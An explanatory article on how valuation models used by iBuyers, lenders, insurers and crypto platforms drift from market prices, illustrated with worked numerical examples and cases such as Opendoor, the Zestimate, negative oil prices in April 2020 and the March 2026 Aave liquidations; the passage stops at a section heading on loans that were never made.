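# Monitoring AI pricing and valuation models for drift and halting their automated decisions

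## Valuation models and the decisions they trigger

A valuation model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates what an asset is worth or what it will sell for. Lenders, insurers, property companies and trading firms use these models because an estimate takes seconds and costs next to nothing. Many firms also let software act on the estimate by sending the offer, approving the loan or selling the collateral, without a person deciding each case. This works while the model fits the market. When prices start to behave differently, an unchanged model's estimates become less accurate, a problem statisticians call drift. Monitoring for drift means checking whether the estimates still agree with prices. A halt stops the estimates from triggering new actions, whether or not the model keeps running.

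Housing is a good first case because most sale prices are recorded and several companies have bought thousands of homes relying on an algorithm. An automated valuation model, or AVM, estimates the value of real estate without an individual appraisal.

### How an AVM works

The traditional AVM is a hedonic model, which treats the price of a house as a sum of prices for its characteristics:

log(price) = a + b₁ × floor area + b₂ × bathrooms + b₃ × age + …

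The developer takes a few thousand past sales, and software finds the values of a, b₁, b₂ and so on that bring the formula's results as close as possible to the prices people paid. To value a house that has not sold, the software puts that house's characteristics into the same formula. *Metrics for evaluating the performance of machine learning based automated valuation models* (2021), a survey of how researchers test AVMs, uses the hedonic model as its benchmark but notes that most AVMs now rely on machine learning, which predicts prices better. A random forest, for instance, averages the predictions of many decision trees, and a neural network passes the characteristics through layers of adjustable weights. Both can capture patterns that a simple sum misses, such as a second bathroom adding more to a large house than to a small one. But they are also harder to interpret, and the survey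 describes an AVM as basically a black box for the user.

Whatever the method, all of the model's price information comes from past sales. Developers test the model on sales they kept out of the fitting. In the survey's own trial, on sales in the Austrian city of Graz, the held-out sales were always the most recent ones, because an AVM is used to price houses that are not yet in its data. Even this test is reliable only to the extent that next month's market resembles last month's.

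The best-known AVM in the United States is the Zestimate, which the property website Zillow publishes for more than 110 million homes. According to Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?*, a neural network combines county and tax records with data from multiple listing services, the shared databases in which estate agents post homes for sale. Where a neighbourhood has few recent sales, the model uses data from an area as large as a county. Zillow updates the estimates several times a week and gives a range around each one. The data leave out some things that the owner knows, and *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of the view, the quality of the nearby park and the state of the neighbour's house.

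Other valuation models work the same way with different assets. A lender's model estimates the chance that a borrower will default, and the lender's software uses that estimate to approve or refuse the loan and set the interest rate. An insurer's model estimates future claims, and the insurer bases the premium on that estimate. Banks and funds use models to value securities that seldom trade, based on interest rates and the prices of similar securities. In some lending, notably against crypto-assets, software sells the collateral once its value, taken from a price feed, falls below a set threshold. An outcome, such as a default, claim, trade or sale, eventually shows whether each estimate was right. A trader can check a price feed against live trades within seconds, while a mortgage lender may wait years to see whether a borrower defaults.

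### Value today, resale price, and resale price after acceptance

A company that buys houses in order to resell them needs to know what a house will fetch later, from an owner who was willing to sell at the company's price. That is some distance from what most AVMs estimate. Write X for the characteristics of a house, P(now) for what it would sell for today and P(later) for what it will sell for at resale. Three averages then look alike and can differ by thousands of dollars:

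- **Value today** is the average of P(now) given X. The Zestimate is of this kind: Zillow describes it as the value of a home today, assuming an ordinary sale at full value, and leaves foreclosure sales out of the data.
- **Resale price** is the average of P(later) given X. It requires a forecast of the market as well as a valuation of the house.
- **Resale price after acceptance** is the average of P(later) given X and given that the owner said yes.

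Suppose a house is worth $300,000 today. If the market falls by 1% a month and the house takes a little over three months to resell, it will resell for about $290,000. Owners who know their cellar is damp are also more likely to accept a given offer, so the average resale price among similar houses whose owners accepted might be $284,000. A buyer who relied on the $300,000 estimate and paid $290,000 would then lose money, even though the estimate was correct.

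The delay in this example is realistic. Buchak and colleagues studied home purchases from 2013 to 2018 by iBuyers, companies that make quick, largely algorithm-based cash offers for homes and resell them. The iBuyers held the median house for roughly 100 days, and about a quarter of the houses took longer than six months to sell.

### One house, from data to resale

Opendoor, the largest iBuyer in the United States, describes how a valuation leads to an offer in its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). An owner enters an address on the website and answers a few questions about the home's condition and features. Software produces a valuation and a measure of confidence in it, and the owner usually receives an offer within minutes. Opendoor says its AI models generate these offers with "limited human intervention".

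The offer is lower than the valuation because Opendoor deducts a 5% service fee and a further discount, the spread, which it adjusts according to how certain the valuation is. If the valuation is $300,000 and the spread is 4%, the owner would receive $273,000, less a deduction for repairs. An adjustment that a firm makes to a model's output, by rule or by management decision, is called an overlay. Mortgage banks also use overlays, generally reducing an AVM's figure before deciding on a loan, according to the survey of AVM metrics.

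People get involved at the next stage, when the owner films the home with an app or an inspector visits. This assessment collects more than 150 data points on average. It is unclear how much human judgement follows, because the annual report describes it in more than one way. In one passage, members of the pricing team review and finalise each offer. Elsewhere, analysts review "many" homes, and Opendoor can underwrite many with minimal manual intervention. Once the owner accepts, a physical inspection can still change the price. After the sale closes, contractors make repairs and Opendoor lists the house at a price its software also helps to set.

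A person can therefore correct the data, change the offer or renegotiate after the inspection. Managers can also widen the spread for a whole city at once, because Opendoor controls all its pricing centrally. After closing, the purchase price is fixed and the only decision left is how to resell. Reviewing offers one at a time is better at catching errors specific to one house than errors that affect every valuation. An analyst who opens the file on the $300,000 house may notice that the model has counted a garage that does not exist. But if every valuation in the city is 3% too high, nothing in that file looks odd, especially if the analyst checks it against the same recent sales that went into the model.

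The margin for such mistakes is thin. If the house resells for $300,000, Opendoor has $27,000 to cover financing, upkeep, selling costs, profit and any repairs beyond the deduction. If it resells for 5% less, $285,000, Opendoor has $12,000. Buchak and colleagues put the iBuyers' typical gross gain between purchase and resale at about 5% of the purchase price.

### Measuring the error

The percentage error of an estimate is the estimate minus the sale price, divided by the sale price. (Some researchers divide by the estimate instead, which gives slightly different figures.) Here are five invented sales, with the result for a company that buys each house at 5% below the estimate and resells it at the sale price:

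| House | Estimate | Sale price | Percentage error | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $202,000 | $200,000 | +1% | +$8,100 |
| B | $255,000 | $250,000 | +2% | +$7,750 |
| C | $297,000 | $300,000 | −1% | +$17,850 |
| D | $440,000 | $400,000 | +10% | −$18,000 |
| E | $392,000 | $350,000 | +12% | −$22,400 |

The median absolute error is the middle error when the errors are ordered by size, ignoring their signs (1, 1, 2, 10, 12), so here it is 2%. Bias is the average of the signed errors (+1, +2, −1, +10 and +12), which is +4.8%, so this model overvalues houses by nearly 5% on average. Finance people often state such figures in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point, so the median error would be 200 basis points and the bias 480.

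The company has lost $6,700 before repairs, despite a median error of only 2%. The median ignores the size and direction of the errors on D and E. Suppose the model had valued house E at $308,000, which is 12% too low. The median absolute error would still be 2% and the bias would be zero, but the same buying rule would earn $73,100 if all five owners sold. The owner of E probably would not accept $292,600 for a house worth $350,000, and without E the gain shrinks to $15,700.

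For this reason, the survey gives bias its own class among the 48 error measures it collects. The other six classes measure the size of errors regardless of direction. It adds that a bank may want cautious valuations, but in its authors' experience customers prefer an unbiased figure and make their own deductions from it.

### How accurate a large AVM is now

Zillow's published median errors for the whole United States were 1.78% for homes on the market and 7.20% for homes off it at its data refresh of August 8, 2026. *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, by the Illinois estate agent Firks, took both figures from Zillow's page three days later. Other published figures for listed homes are similar. HomeLight's *What’s the Most Accurate Home Value Website?* gives 1.74% for May 2026, and Redfin, a competing property website, gives an undated 1.96% for its own AVM.

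Most of the gap between the two Zillow figures probably comes from the asking price. Once a home is on the market, the model uses its list price, its description and the number of days it has been for sale. Zillow says that the estimate does not simply mirror the list price, but the list price usually reflects the judgement of an owner and an agent who have been inside the house. The timing of the test also lowers the error for listed homes. Firks points out that the figure for these homes compares the sale price with the last Zestimate before the home went under contract, by which time the model has had all of this information. In an older discussion of how analysts usually test AVMs, Zillow described a harder test, which compares the final price with an estimate from before the listing. It paired this test with the hit rate, the share of homes that get an estimate at all. The hit rate matters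 because Zillow withholds a Zestimate when the model's uncertainty is too great, and those homes cannot add to the published error.

The 7.20% figure is more relevant to automated buying because an iBuyer often has no asking price to go on. Buchak and colleagues found that sellers to iBuyers were about 27 percentage points less likely than other sellers to have listed the home first. Half of Zillow's off-market estimates miss by more than 7.20%, which is larger than the iBuyers' gross gain of about 5%. An iBuyer's own errors should be smaller because it inspects the house and can choose which houses to bid on. Within the cities they served, the iBuyers in the study bought nothing from the quarter of homes that were hardest to price. Neither of Zillow's figures measures bias, since a model that overvalues every home by 7.20% can have the same median absolute error as one whose errors cancel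 out.

### Why automation changes the risk

Errors that differ from house to house tend to cancel when averaged, but an error that all the estimates share does not shrink. If a model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10%, their average over n houses has a standard deviation of 10% divided by the square root of n.

Opendoor signed 6,908 contracts to buy homes in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026). Over that many homes, independent errors of 10% average out to about 0.12%, while a shared overvaluation of 2% remains 2%. Opendoor's 2025 revenue of $4.4 billion from some 11,700 homes works out at about $376,000 a home. At that price, each percentage point of shared error on the quarter's contracts would cost around $26 million if all of them closed. Opendoor argues in its annual report that buying across many markets and types of home lowers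 its risk per home. This reduces the risk from mistakes about particular houses and slumps in particular cities, but not from a fault in the model that prices all the homes.

Human valuers make shared mistakes too, since they read the same past sales and can all be slow to notice a turn in the market. But they disagree, which cancels part of the error, and they work slowly. When a company uses a single model, there are no other valuations to offset its errors, and in the second quarter of 2026 Opendoor's model was feeding about 76 contracts a day. If a house takes 100 days to resell, the company at that pace signs about 7,600 more contracts before the first one produces a sale price to check the estimate against.

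Opendoor says its models recalibrate to market signals daily, so it can make corrections before homes resell. Visits and visitor feedback on its listed homes also provide some early evidence of demand. Recalibration changes only future offers, and the company warns investors that the homes it already owns or has under contract remain exposed to later market changes.

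## What counts as drift from the market

Opendoor's daily recalibration helps when the market has moved. But a run of bad valuations can have other causes, and refitting the model makes some of those problems worse. Before anyone retrains or halts a model, they need to know whether the relation between houses and their prices has changed or the errors have another cause.

### The formal definition

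Let X stand for the characteristics of an asset, as before, and Y for its outcome, such as a sale price. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of characteristics and price. It is the product of two parts:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X) describes which houses come up for sale, and P(Y|X) describes what houses with given characteristics sell for. A valuation model estimates the average price of such houses. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), while input shift is a change in P(X) alone. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to respond when a model deteriorates, uses "drift" only for concept drift.

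Suppose a city has two kinds of house, small and large. A developer fits a model to the sales in the first row below, and from then on the model values small houses at $200,000 and large ones at $400,000.

| | Share of large houses | Price, small | Price, large | Average sale price | Model's error on large houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When fitted | 30% | $200,000 | $400,000 | $260,000 | 0% |
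| Input shift | 50% | $200,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 | 0% |
| Concept drift | 30% | $200,000 | $360,000 | $248,000 | +11% |
| Both at once | 40% | $200,000 | $350,000 | $260,000 | +14% |

Input shift alone raises the average sale price by 15%, although no house has gained value, and the model is still accurate. When both changes happen at once, the average stays the same, but the model overvalues large houses by 14%. A company that monitored only average prices would miss this costly error and react needlessly to input shift alone.

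Input shift can still raise a model's overall error if the model was always less accurate on some houses than on others. If its average error is 2% on small houses and 8% on large ones, an increase in the share of large houses from 30% to 50% raises the overall error from 3.8% to 5%. More data on large houses would help, but discarding the old sales would not, because they still describe the market correctly.

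Researchers often list a change in P(Y), the overall distribution of outcomes, as a third type, although it is not a separate part of the formula and, as the table shows, can result from either input shift or concept drift. It is most useful in lending, where defaults can become more common while defaulters' characteristics stay much the same. Suppose 2% of borrowers default, and an applicant has characteristics that are five times as common among defaulters as among those who repay. The applicant's odds of default are then 5 × 2/98, a probability of 9.3%. If the overall default rate doubles to 4%, the same calculation gives 17.2%. A lender that refuses anyone above 10% would still approve this applicant if it used the old estimate. Solozobov (2026) likewise says in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that thresholds stop being valid when the base rate moves. This is strictly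 concept drift too, since the chance of default given X has changed, but the lender can correct it by updating only the model's base rate.

Whether a change counts as concept drift or input shift also depends on which inputs the developer chose. When mortgage rates rise and buyers can afford less, a model without the mortgage rate as an input undergoes concept drift, because a house with the same description now sells for less. If the rate is an input, the same event is an input shift, and the model may still value houses accurately if its training data include sales from a time of high rates.

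For an iBuyer, the outcome to predict, Y, is the resale price of houses whose owners accepted its offer, and that price can drift even when ordinary house values don't change. If a rival starts to pay more and attracts the owners of sound houses, the iBuyer is left with houses that resell for less because of defects such as damp cellars. Tests of an automated valuation model (AVM) against ordinary sales would not show this change.

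### Abrupt, gradual and recurring change

A new tax on second homes can change prices in a holiday town within weeks of taking effect. The developer should then drop most sales from before the tax, even though that leaves little data for fitting the model. The value of a spare room, by contrast, may rise over several years as more people work from home. Giving recent sales more weight is usually enough to keep the model accurate in that case.

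Solozobov notes that gradual drift can stay below detection thresholds for long periods, whereas abrupt drift produces a sharp signal. If a model's overvaluation grows by half a percentage point a month, each month looks much like the one before, but the overvaluation reaches 5% in ten months, which equals the iBuyers' entire typical gross gain.

Some market changes recur with the seasons. If houses in a city sell for more in May than in December, a model that doesn't use the date as an input will estimate prices too low every spring and too high every winter. If the developer refits it each January on the latest winter sales, its estimates will be too low again by May. The developer should include the month as an input, or save the model fitted to spring sales and reuse it each spring.

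### Errors with other causes

Suppose a model's valuations were 3% too high, on average, across last month's sales. If there were only 25 sales, and their errors were independent with a standard deviation of 10%, the average error would have a standard deviation of 2%. Ordinary volatility would then produce an average error of at least 3%, high or low, about one month in seven. The sensible response is to wait for more sales before refitting the model, because refitting it to every chance fluctuation would make its valuations jump about for no reason. With 2,500 sales, the standard deviation would be 0.2%, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation for a 3% error.

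A lasting rise in volatility changes P(Y|X) even when its average stays the same. For example, valuation errors may still average zero while their standard deviation rises from 10% to 15%. The valuations then need no correction, but a company that sets its spread by how certain a valuation is should widen the spread.

The 3% error may also have been there since launch, perhaps because the developer left out flood risk. If the company kept the figures, comparing the current error with the error at launch will show this. Retraining on newer sales will not fix the error unless someone adds flood risk to X. Cohen, Snow and Szpruch (2021), in *Black-box model risk in finance*, describe a version that is harder to detect. An option pricing model might have data only from a calm period, and because prices follow only one path, nobody can observe what they would have done if that period had been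 turbulent. Such a model passes its tests and fails when the market becomes turbulent. The model never had a sound estimate for those conditions, although its failure looks like drift because the market has changed. Its developer needs data from earlier or simulated crises.

A data fault can look just like a market fall to anyone who tracks only the model's errors. Suppose a model values houses at $200 a square foot, and the company's data supplier starts counting basements as living space. A 1,500-square-foot house worth $300,000 is now listed as 1,650 square feet, so the model values it at $330,000.

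If the developer refits the model to these data, the best price per square foot becomes $182. Valuations are right again, so the market appears to have fallen. When the supplier corrects the feed, the same house is recorded as 1,500 square feet, and the model values it at $273,000, which is 9% too low. If the fault had affected only some counties, the refitted model would have undervalued houses in the others immediately. Sadeghian and colleagues explain that a fault changes the observed P(X) but not the relation the model should learn, so adapting to it is a mistake. Cohen and colleagues add that models built from data are more sensitive to data errors than handcrafted formulas, because the training data become part of the model. The company should repair the feed first and, if it has already retrained the model, return to the previous version.

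The experimental evidence for this advice is weaker than the reasoning behind it. When Sadeghian and colleagues deliberately corrupted a stream of data, their system returned to earlier models but scored worse than policies that kept retraining. Their score counts correct predictions and subtracts penalties for retraining, alerts and reversals, so a short fault may lower it only slightly if the refit that follows carries a small penalty. In house buying the harm lasts longer, because the company still owns the houses it overpaid for during the fault.

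Lastly, managers may have overridden a sound model. If the model values a house at $300,000 and managers add a 3% overlay to attract more sellers, the company pays $309,000 for a house that resells at $300,000. Retraining the model won't fix this, because the overlay is added to whatever value the model produces. Managers have to change the overlay. To detect the problem, the company must store the model's original value alongside each final offer. Outsiders seldom see both, which is partly why people still disagree about what went wrong at Zillow Offers, Zillow's former home-buying business.

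### Oil below zero

The price of US crude oil in April 2020 fits several of these descriptions. A futures contract fixes a price today for delivery later. According to the CFTC's *Trading in NYMEX WTI Crude Oil Futures Contract* (2020), a staff report from the US derivatives regulator, the contract for May delivery opened the session of April 20 at $17.73 a barrel and settled at −$37.63. No contract in the series had traded below zero in the 37 years since trading began. The pandemic had cut demand for oil, storage at the delivery point was filling up, and holders who could not take delivery had to sell.

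The usual models for pricing oil options could not represent negative futures prices. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell at a fixed price, K. Black–Scholes-type formulas use ln(F/K), the logarithm of the futures price F divided by K, and a negative number has no logarithm. The Bachelier model uses the difference F − K instead, so it can handle prices above or below zero.

Was this drift? The market had changed, but the assumption that prices stay positive was already false as a general rule, since natural gas in West Texas had traded below zero in March 2019. The flaw had just never mattered for oil. Refitting the old formula to April's prices would have left that assumption in place, so the only real remedy was a different model.

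The exchange group that lists the contract had prepared for this. On April 8, its clearing house, CME Clearing (2020), announced that it might switch to the Bachelier model if oil futures settled between $8 and $11, and would switch if they settled below $8. The May contract closed at $18.27 on Friday, April 17, and next settled below zero, passing both levels in a single session. CME Clearing announced the switch on April 21 in *Switch to Bachelier Options Pricing Model* (2020), and it took effect the next day. On August 31, when oil was well above zero and the flaw in the earlier models no longer mattered, the clearing house went back to them under its *Transition Back to Whaley and Black 76 Options Pricing Methodology* (2020).

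The CFTC found in *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021) that the broker's market-data system had rejected real negative prices as errors. The firm's credit system therefore overstated the value of customers' accounts and did not try to close positions that lacked enough collateral. Customers could not enter orders to sell once the price was below zero. The firm put customers' losses at more than $82.57 million, compensated 272 of them and paid a penalty of $1.75 million. Rejecting values thought to be impossible helps protect against faulty feeds, but someone has to keep the list of those values up to date.

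### Lending models in the pandemic

The pandemic disrupted lending models too. In a 2020 Bank of England survey, about a third of banks reported that the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse.

In 2020, more applicants had lost income, which is an input shift. Lenders also let many borrowers postpone payments, so someone who lost a job that year could be less likely to default than a similar person a year earlier, which is concept drift. And if a lender did not record a postponed payment as a missed one, its default figures no longer measured quite the same thing. A model refitted to that year's data could have given unemployment almost no weight just as the relief was about to end. A temporary overlay was probably safer than a refit while the relief lasted, because the lender could remove it afterwards.

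### A wrong price on a crypto lending platform

On March 10, 2026, a price error triggered about $26 million of automatic liquidations on Aave, a platform where people borrow against crypto-assets. Aave's software allows the sale of a borrower's collateral when their health factor, which measures collateral value relative to debt, falls below 1.

The collateral in this case was wstETH, a token whose exchange rate against a related token, stETH, rises slowly as it earns a return. Aave puts a cap on the rate it will accept, so that nobody can inflate the rate and borrow against value that does not exist. The cap starts from a reference rate on a reference date and adds the growth permitted since then. Chaos Labs, Aave's risk manager, traced the error in its *Post-Mortem* (2026):

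1. Software tried to raise the reference rate from 1.1572 to 1.2282, the correct figure for a week earlier.
2. The platform's code allows a rise of only 3% every three days, so the reference rate stopped at 1.1919.
3. The software still set the reference date to a week earlier, as if the full update had gone through.
4. The resulting cap was about 1.1939, below the true rate, and the platform used the cap in place of the true rate.

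This cut the value of the collateral by about 2.85%. A borrower's health factor of 1.02 would have dropped to 0.99. Liquidators, the traders who carry out these sales, took 10,938 wstETH of collateral from 34 accounts and gained about 499 ETH.

This was not drift, because no market price had moved. It was a data fault for the liquidation software, but it was also a fault in a protective rule, which had replaced a correct exchange rate. Either way, the remedy was to correct the cap, which Chaos Labs did by hand. LlamaRisk (2026), in a reply to the *Post-Mortem*, identified the update as the first from a newly deployed automated agent and argued that comparing the new cap with the live rate beforehand would have exposed the mistake.

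Checking whether a price looks plausible would probably not have helped, because crypto prices often move by 2.85%. It might have helped Moonwell, another lending platform, which in February 2026 priced a token worth around $2,200 at just over a dollar and was left with $1.78 million in bad debt (Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*). But a plausibility check also kept the true oil price out of Interactive Brokers' systems. The size of a price move is therefore a poor guide to whether it is real. A second, independent price is a better guide, and is most useful in a crisis. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026), an analysis of crypto lending risk, argues that feed errors are plausibly more common then, because volatility makes manipulation more profitable and congested networks delay updates.

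### Is the market price the right standard?

So far Y has been the sale price, which can be a poor measure of value. An owner facing foreclosure may accept 15% less than a patient seller would, and in a neighbourhood with three sales a year, one such sale can make an accurate model look inaccurate.

Large markets can also produce misleading prices. In *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report*, Berkovitz (2020), a CFTC commissioner, objected that the regulator's staff had not explained why the price of oil futures diverged from the price of physical oil on April 20. The contract settled at $10.01 the next day, although supply and demand were much the same. Manipulation is one possible explanation. In *Class Certified In Suit Over Oil Market's Historic Price Crash*, Perera (2025) reported that a federal judge had allowed a group of futures traders to sue together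 over an alleged scheme by Vega Capital London and 12 of its traders. That ruling does not settle whether the scheme existed.

The gap between prices is clearer in an example from crypto. During a market crash on October 10, 2025, USDe, a token meant to be worth $1, briefly fell below $0.66 on the exchange Binance but fell much less on other exchanges. The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* reported that Binance valued customers' collateral at its own prices, which led to forced liquidations. It quoted the investor Haseeb Qureshi, who argued that a good liquidation system does not react to flash crashes. Binance has since changed the index it uses for such tokens and paid users about $283 million, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025).

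But anyone who must trade at a bad price loses real money. Berkovitz himself pointed out that many oil companies have contracts tied to that day's settlement price. Interactive Brokers' customers owed the difference down to −$37.63 regardless of what a barrel was worth in Texas, and the firm took on the loss when it compensated them. Likewise, an iBuyer that has to sell thousands of houses in a falling market cannot recover its money by showing that a patient owner would have got more.

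This reply is convincing for a company that has to trade. The distressed price may still be weak evidence of what the next house will sell for, and the developer may be right to exclude it from the training data. But the price belongs in the company's record of gains and losses, and it can be a reason to stop buying even if the model's estimates of ordinary value are sound.

Exchanges occasionally cancel trades. In 2022 the London Metal Exchange cancelled $12 billion of nickel trades after traders caught in a squeeze drove up the price (Bloomberg, *Hedge Funds Drop Lawsuits Against LME Over Nickel Crisis*, 2025). London's High Court upheld the exchange's power to do so in exceptional circumstances (Insurance Journal, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*, 2023). A firm that had already scored its model against those trades would have had to remove them from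 the comparison.

Companies should decide in advance which market, which period and which kinds of sale count as the outcome. If they choose afterwards, they can explain away almost any loss as an unrepresentative price. A lender that can wait has good reason to use a price averaged over time, so that a dip lasting a few minutes does not trigger sales of collateral. However, *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) points out that an averaged price lags behind the market, so the lender usually has to offer smaller loans against the same collateral.

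## Why drift goes unnoticed

After a company decides which prices to treat as the outcome, it still has to wait for them. Those prices cover only the deals that both sides accepted, and the model's own published estimates may have raised or lowered them. Each of these problems can hide a change in the market even from a company that checks its model conscientiously.

### Waiting for outcomes

The iBuyers that Buchak and colleagues studied typically waited about 100 days for a home's resale price. Lenders wait longer, because banks usually count a loan as in default once a payment is 90 days overdue. If the first payment is due a month after the borrower gets the money, the earliest default appears after about four months, and most defaults come much later. Solozobov puts the delay for insurance claims at months to years. A pipe may burst eleven months after the insurer set the premium, and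 a serious injury claim can take years to settle. Card fraud comes to light sooner, because customers usually report unauthorized charges within days or weeks.

The number of decisions a company makes before it can check the first one is its daily rate multiplied by the number of days it must wait to check a decision. Opendoor's rate below comes from its contracts in the second quarter of 2026, and the other rates are invented.

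| Decision | Number per day | Delay | Decisions made in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home purchase (Opendoor) | 76 | 100 days to a typical resale | 7,600 |
| Loan approval | 200 | 120 days to the earliest default | 24,000 |
| Loan approval | 200 | 1 year of repayments | 73,000 |
| Insurance policy | 500 | 18 months to a typical settled claim | 274,000 |

The earliest outcomes can also mislead. Buchak and colleagues found that iBuyers listed houses for 2.3% more than ordinary sellers asked for similar ones, then cut the price more aggressively if nobody bought. The houses that sell quickly are therefore probably the ones that needed no cut. Suppose a company buys 100 houses in January for $285,000 each. By the end of March it has sold 30 of them for an average of $300,000, a gain of $15,000 a house. The other 70 sell over the summer for $280,000 each. The average gain on all 100 houses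 is $1,000, but in April the company could only calculate the $15,000 average from the first 30.

Growth has a similar effect in lending. If a lender made 10,000 loans a year ago and 400 have defaulted, its default rate is 4%. If it then makes another 10,000 loans in three months, the rate across all its loans drops to 2%, only because the new loans are too recent to have defaulted.

An iBuyer can learn about the general market sooner than this by running its current model on houses that other people have just sold, but even those prices are out of date by the time they are published. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, tracked homes for sale on Zillow in 2019 and 2020. In Boston, homes found a buyer an average of 39 days after listing and closed 74 days after listing. In Pittsburgh, the averages were 30 and 72 days. The price a buyer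 and seller agree on therefore tends to become public five or six weeks later. In Texas it may never become public, because the state does not require disclosure, and the researchers had to exclude Austin from their analysis of sale prices.

Solozobov notes that six months or more can pass between spotting a possible problem and confirming it from outcomes, and that regulated financial firms must also test and validate a new version of their software before they use it. While outcomes are pending, some monitoring methods look for indirect signs of a problem, but a model's inputs can look normal while their relation to the outcome changes.

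### Owners accept the offers that are too high

Suppose a company makes offers on many houses, each worth exactly $300,000. Its model is right on average, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5%, or $15,000. The company offers its estimate minus a 5% fee, or about $15,000. Owners know what their houses are worth and will take up to 3% less for a quick sale, so they accept any offer of at least $291,000.

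An owner will then accept only if the estimate is at least $306,000, which is 2% too high. For normal errors, there is a standard formula for the average error on the houses the company buys:

average error on purchases = m + s × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (2% − m) / s

Here m is the model's average error over all houses and s is the standard deviation of those errors. φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the area under the curve beyond z, which equals the share of owners who accept. With m = 0 and s = 5%, z is 0.4. About 34% of owners accept, and the average error on their houses is 5% × 0.368 / 0.345, or 5.3%.

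The model's error on the houses the company buys is larger than the company's fee, so the company loses 0.3% on each one before any other costs. For the houses whose owners refused to sell, the model's valuations were 2.8% too low on average. A test on all the houses would average the two sets of errors together and they would cancel out, but the company earns nothing from the houses it didn't buy.

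If the market then falls by 3% and the model's estimates don't reflect it, houses now worth $300,000 get an average estimate of $309,000, so m is 3% and z is −0.2. The share of owners who accept rises to 58%. The average error on purchases becomes 3% + 5% × 0.391 / 0.579, or 6.4%, and the loss on each house is 1.4%. Because the company loses four times as much per house and buys two thirds more houses, its total loss grows nearly sevenfold, from about $355,000 to $2.39 million for every 1,000 offers.

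Resale prices will eventually show that something is wrong, but they will understate the problem. The model's average error on purchased houses has risen by only one percentage point, although the market has fallen by three. Before the fall, owners accepted offers only when the model had made a fairly large error in their favour. Now owners whose houses the model had valued slightly too low for the old market also accept, and the smaller errors on those houses hold the average down.

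### Acceptance as a warning

Without waiting for resales, the company can see that more owners are accepting its offers. Among 100 offers, chance would typically move the number of acceptances by about five in either direction, but here it rises by more than 20. A sales team may mistake this increase for good news.

A rise in acceptance is sometimes good news. Suppose the market has not moved, but owners have become keener to sell and will now take up to 6% below true value. Acceptance again rises to 58%, but the average error on purchases falls to 3.4% and the company makes money. The error can also grow while acceptance stays the same. If the market falls by 3% and owners, like the company, have not noticed, they still judge offers by the old prices. Acceptance stays at 34%, but the average error on purchases climbs to 8.3%.

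| | Before the fall | 3% fall, owners know | 3% fall, owners don't know | No fall, keener owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, all houses | 0% | +3% | +3% | 0% |
| Owners who accept | 34% | 58% | 34% | 58% |
| Average error, purchases | +5.3% | +6.4% | +8.3% | +3.4% |
| Gain or loss per purchase | −0.3% | −1.4% | −3.3% | +1.6% |
| Gain or loss per 1,000 offers | −$0.36m | −$2.39m | −$3.46m | +$2.82m |

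The acceptance rate measures the gap between the company's offers and what owners will take. A sudden rise is a good reason to check recent local sales immediately. A steady rate is only weak evidence that the offers match the market, particularly at the start of a downturn, when owners may still expect last year's prices.

Real owners are also less well informed than the ones in this example. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023) cites older studies that put valuation errors in the housing market at between 5% and 16% before pricing algorithms existed. If the owners' own valuations have random errors with a standard deviation of 5%, some owners accept only because they undervalue their house. About 39% then accept, and the average error on purchases is 3.5%. Selection still uses up most of the company's 5% fee, but leaves it 1.5 percentage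 points.

### What happened to real iBuyers

Economists call this problem adverse selection. The people who accept an offer tend to be those the buyer would least like to buy from. Buchak and colleagues looked for it in records of house sales in five US markets. Location, date and recorded characteristics explained more than 80% of the price variation in iBuyers' deals but only 68% in other deals, probably because ordinary buyers also respond to things that the owner knows but the records leave out. The iBuyers earned their lowest returns on the houses that were hardest to price from the records, as one would expect if owners were using what they knew.

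The iBuyers still made money on a typical house before costs. They paid about 3.6 percentage points less than other buyers for similar houses, roughly $9,000, and they avoided houses that were hard to value or slow to sell. So they could control the cost of adverse selection, at least between 2013 and 2018. But house prices were rising for most of that time, which would have hidden some overpayment.

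A slower and more careful valuation would reduce the problem, but it would also remove the reason to sell to an iBuyer. In a simulation of the housing market that Buchak and colleagues fitted to their data, a dealer that had perfect information but could not buy quickly attracted almost no customers. When an iBuyer bought quickly but could judge houses only by their recorded features, its market share fell from roughly 5% to just above 1%.

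Lower offers are also an imperfect answer. If the company in the example raises its fee from 5% to 8%, only 16% of owners accept, and they are the ones whose houses it has overvalued most, by an average of 7.6%. The higher fee improves the company's result by only 0.7 points, from a loss of 0.3% to a gain of 0.4%. Buchak and colleagues describe the same process in slow markets. Houses that take longer to sell cost more to hold, so the iBuyer has to offer less, and the owners of good houses turn it down. Since falling markets are usually slow, adverse selection is likely to get worse just as the model becomes out of date.

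Zhang, Lu and Gui, in *iBuyer vs Agent*, propose changing how the iBuyer pays sellers instead. In their theoretical model, an iBuyer that relies on what sellers report about their homes may fail to break even unless it has enough market power to resell at competitive prices. They find that the iBuyer does better if it adjusts the cash offer and makes a later payment that depends on the resale price. Such a contract should also limit the damage from drift, because part of the price would not be set until the home was resold. But sellers would have to wait for some of their money, and many chose an iBuyer to avoid waiting.

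### Loans that were never made

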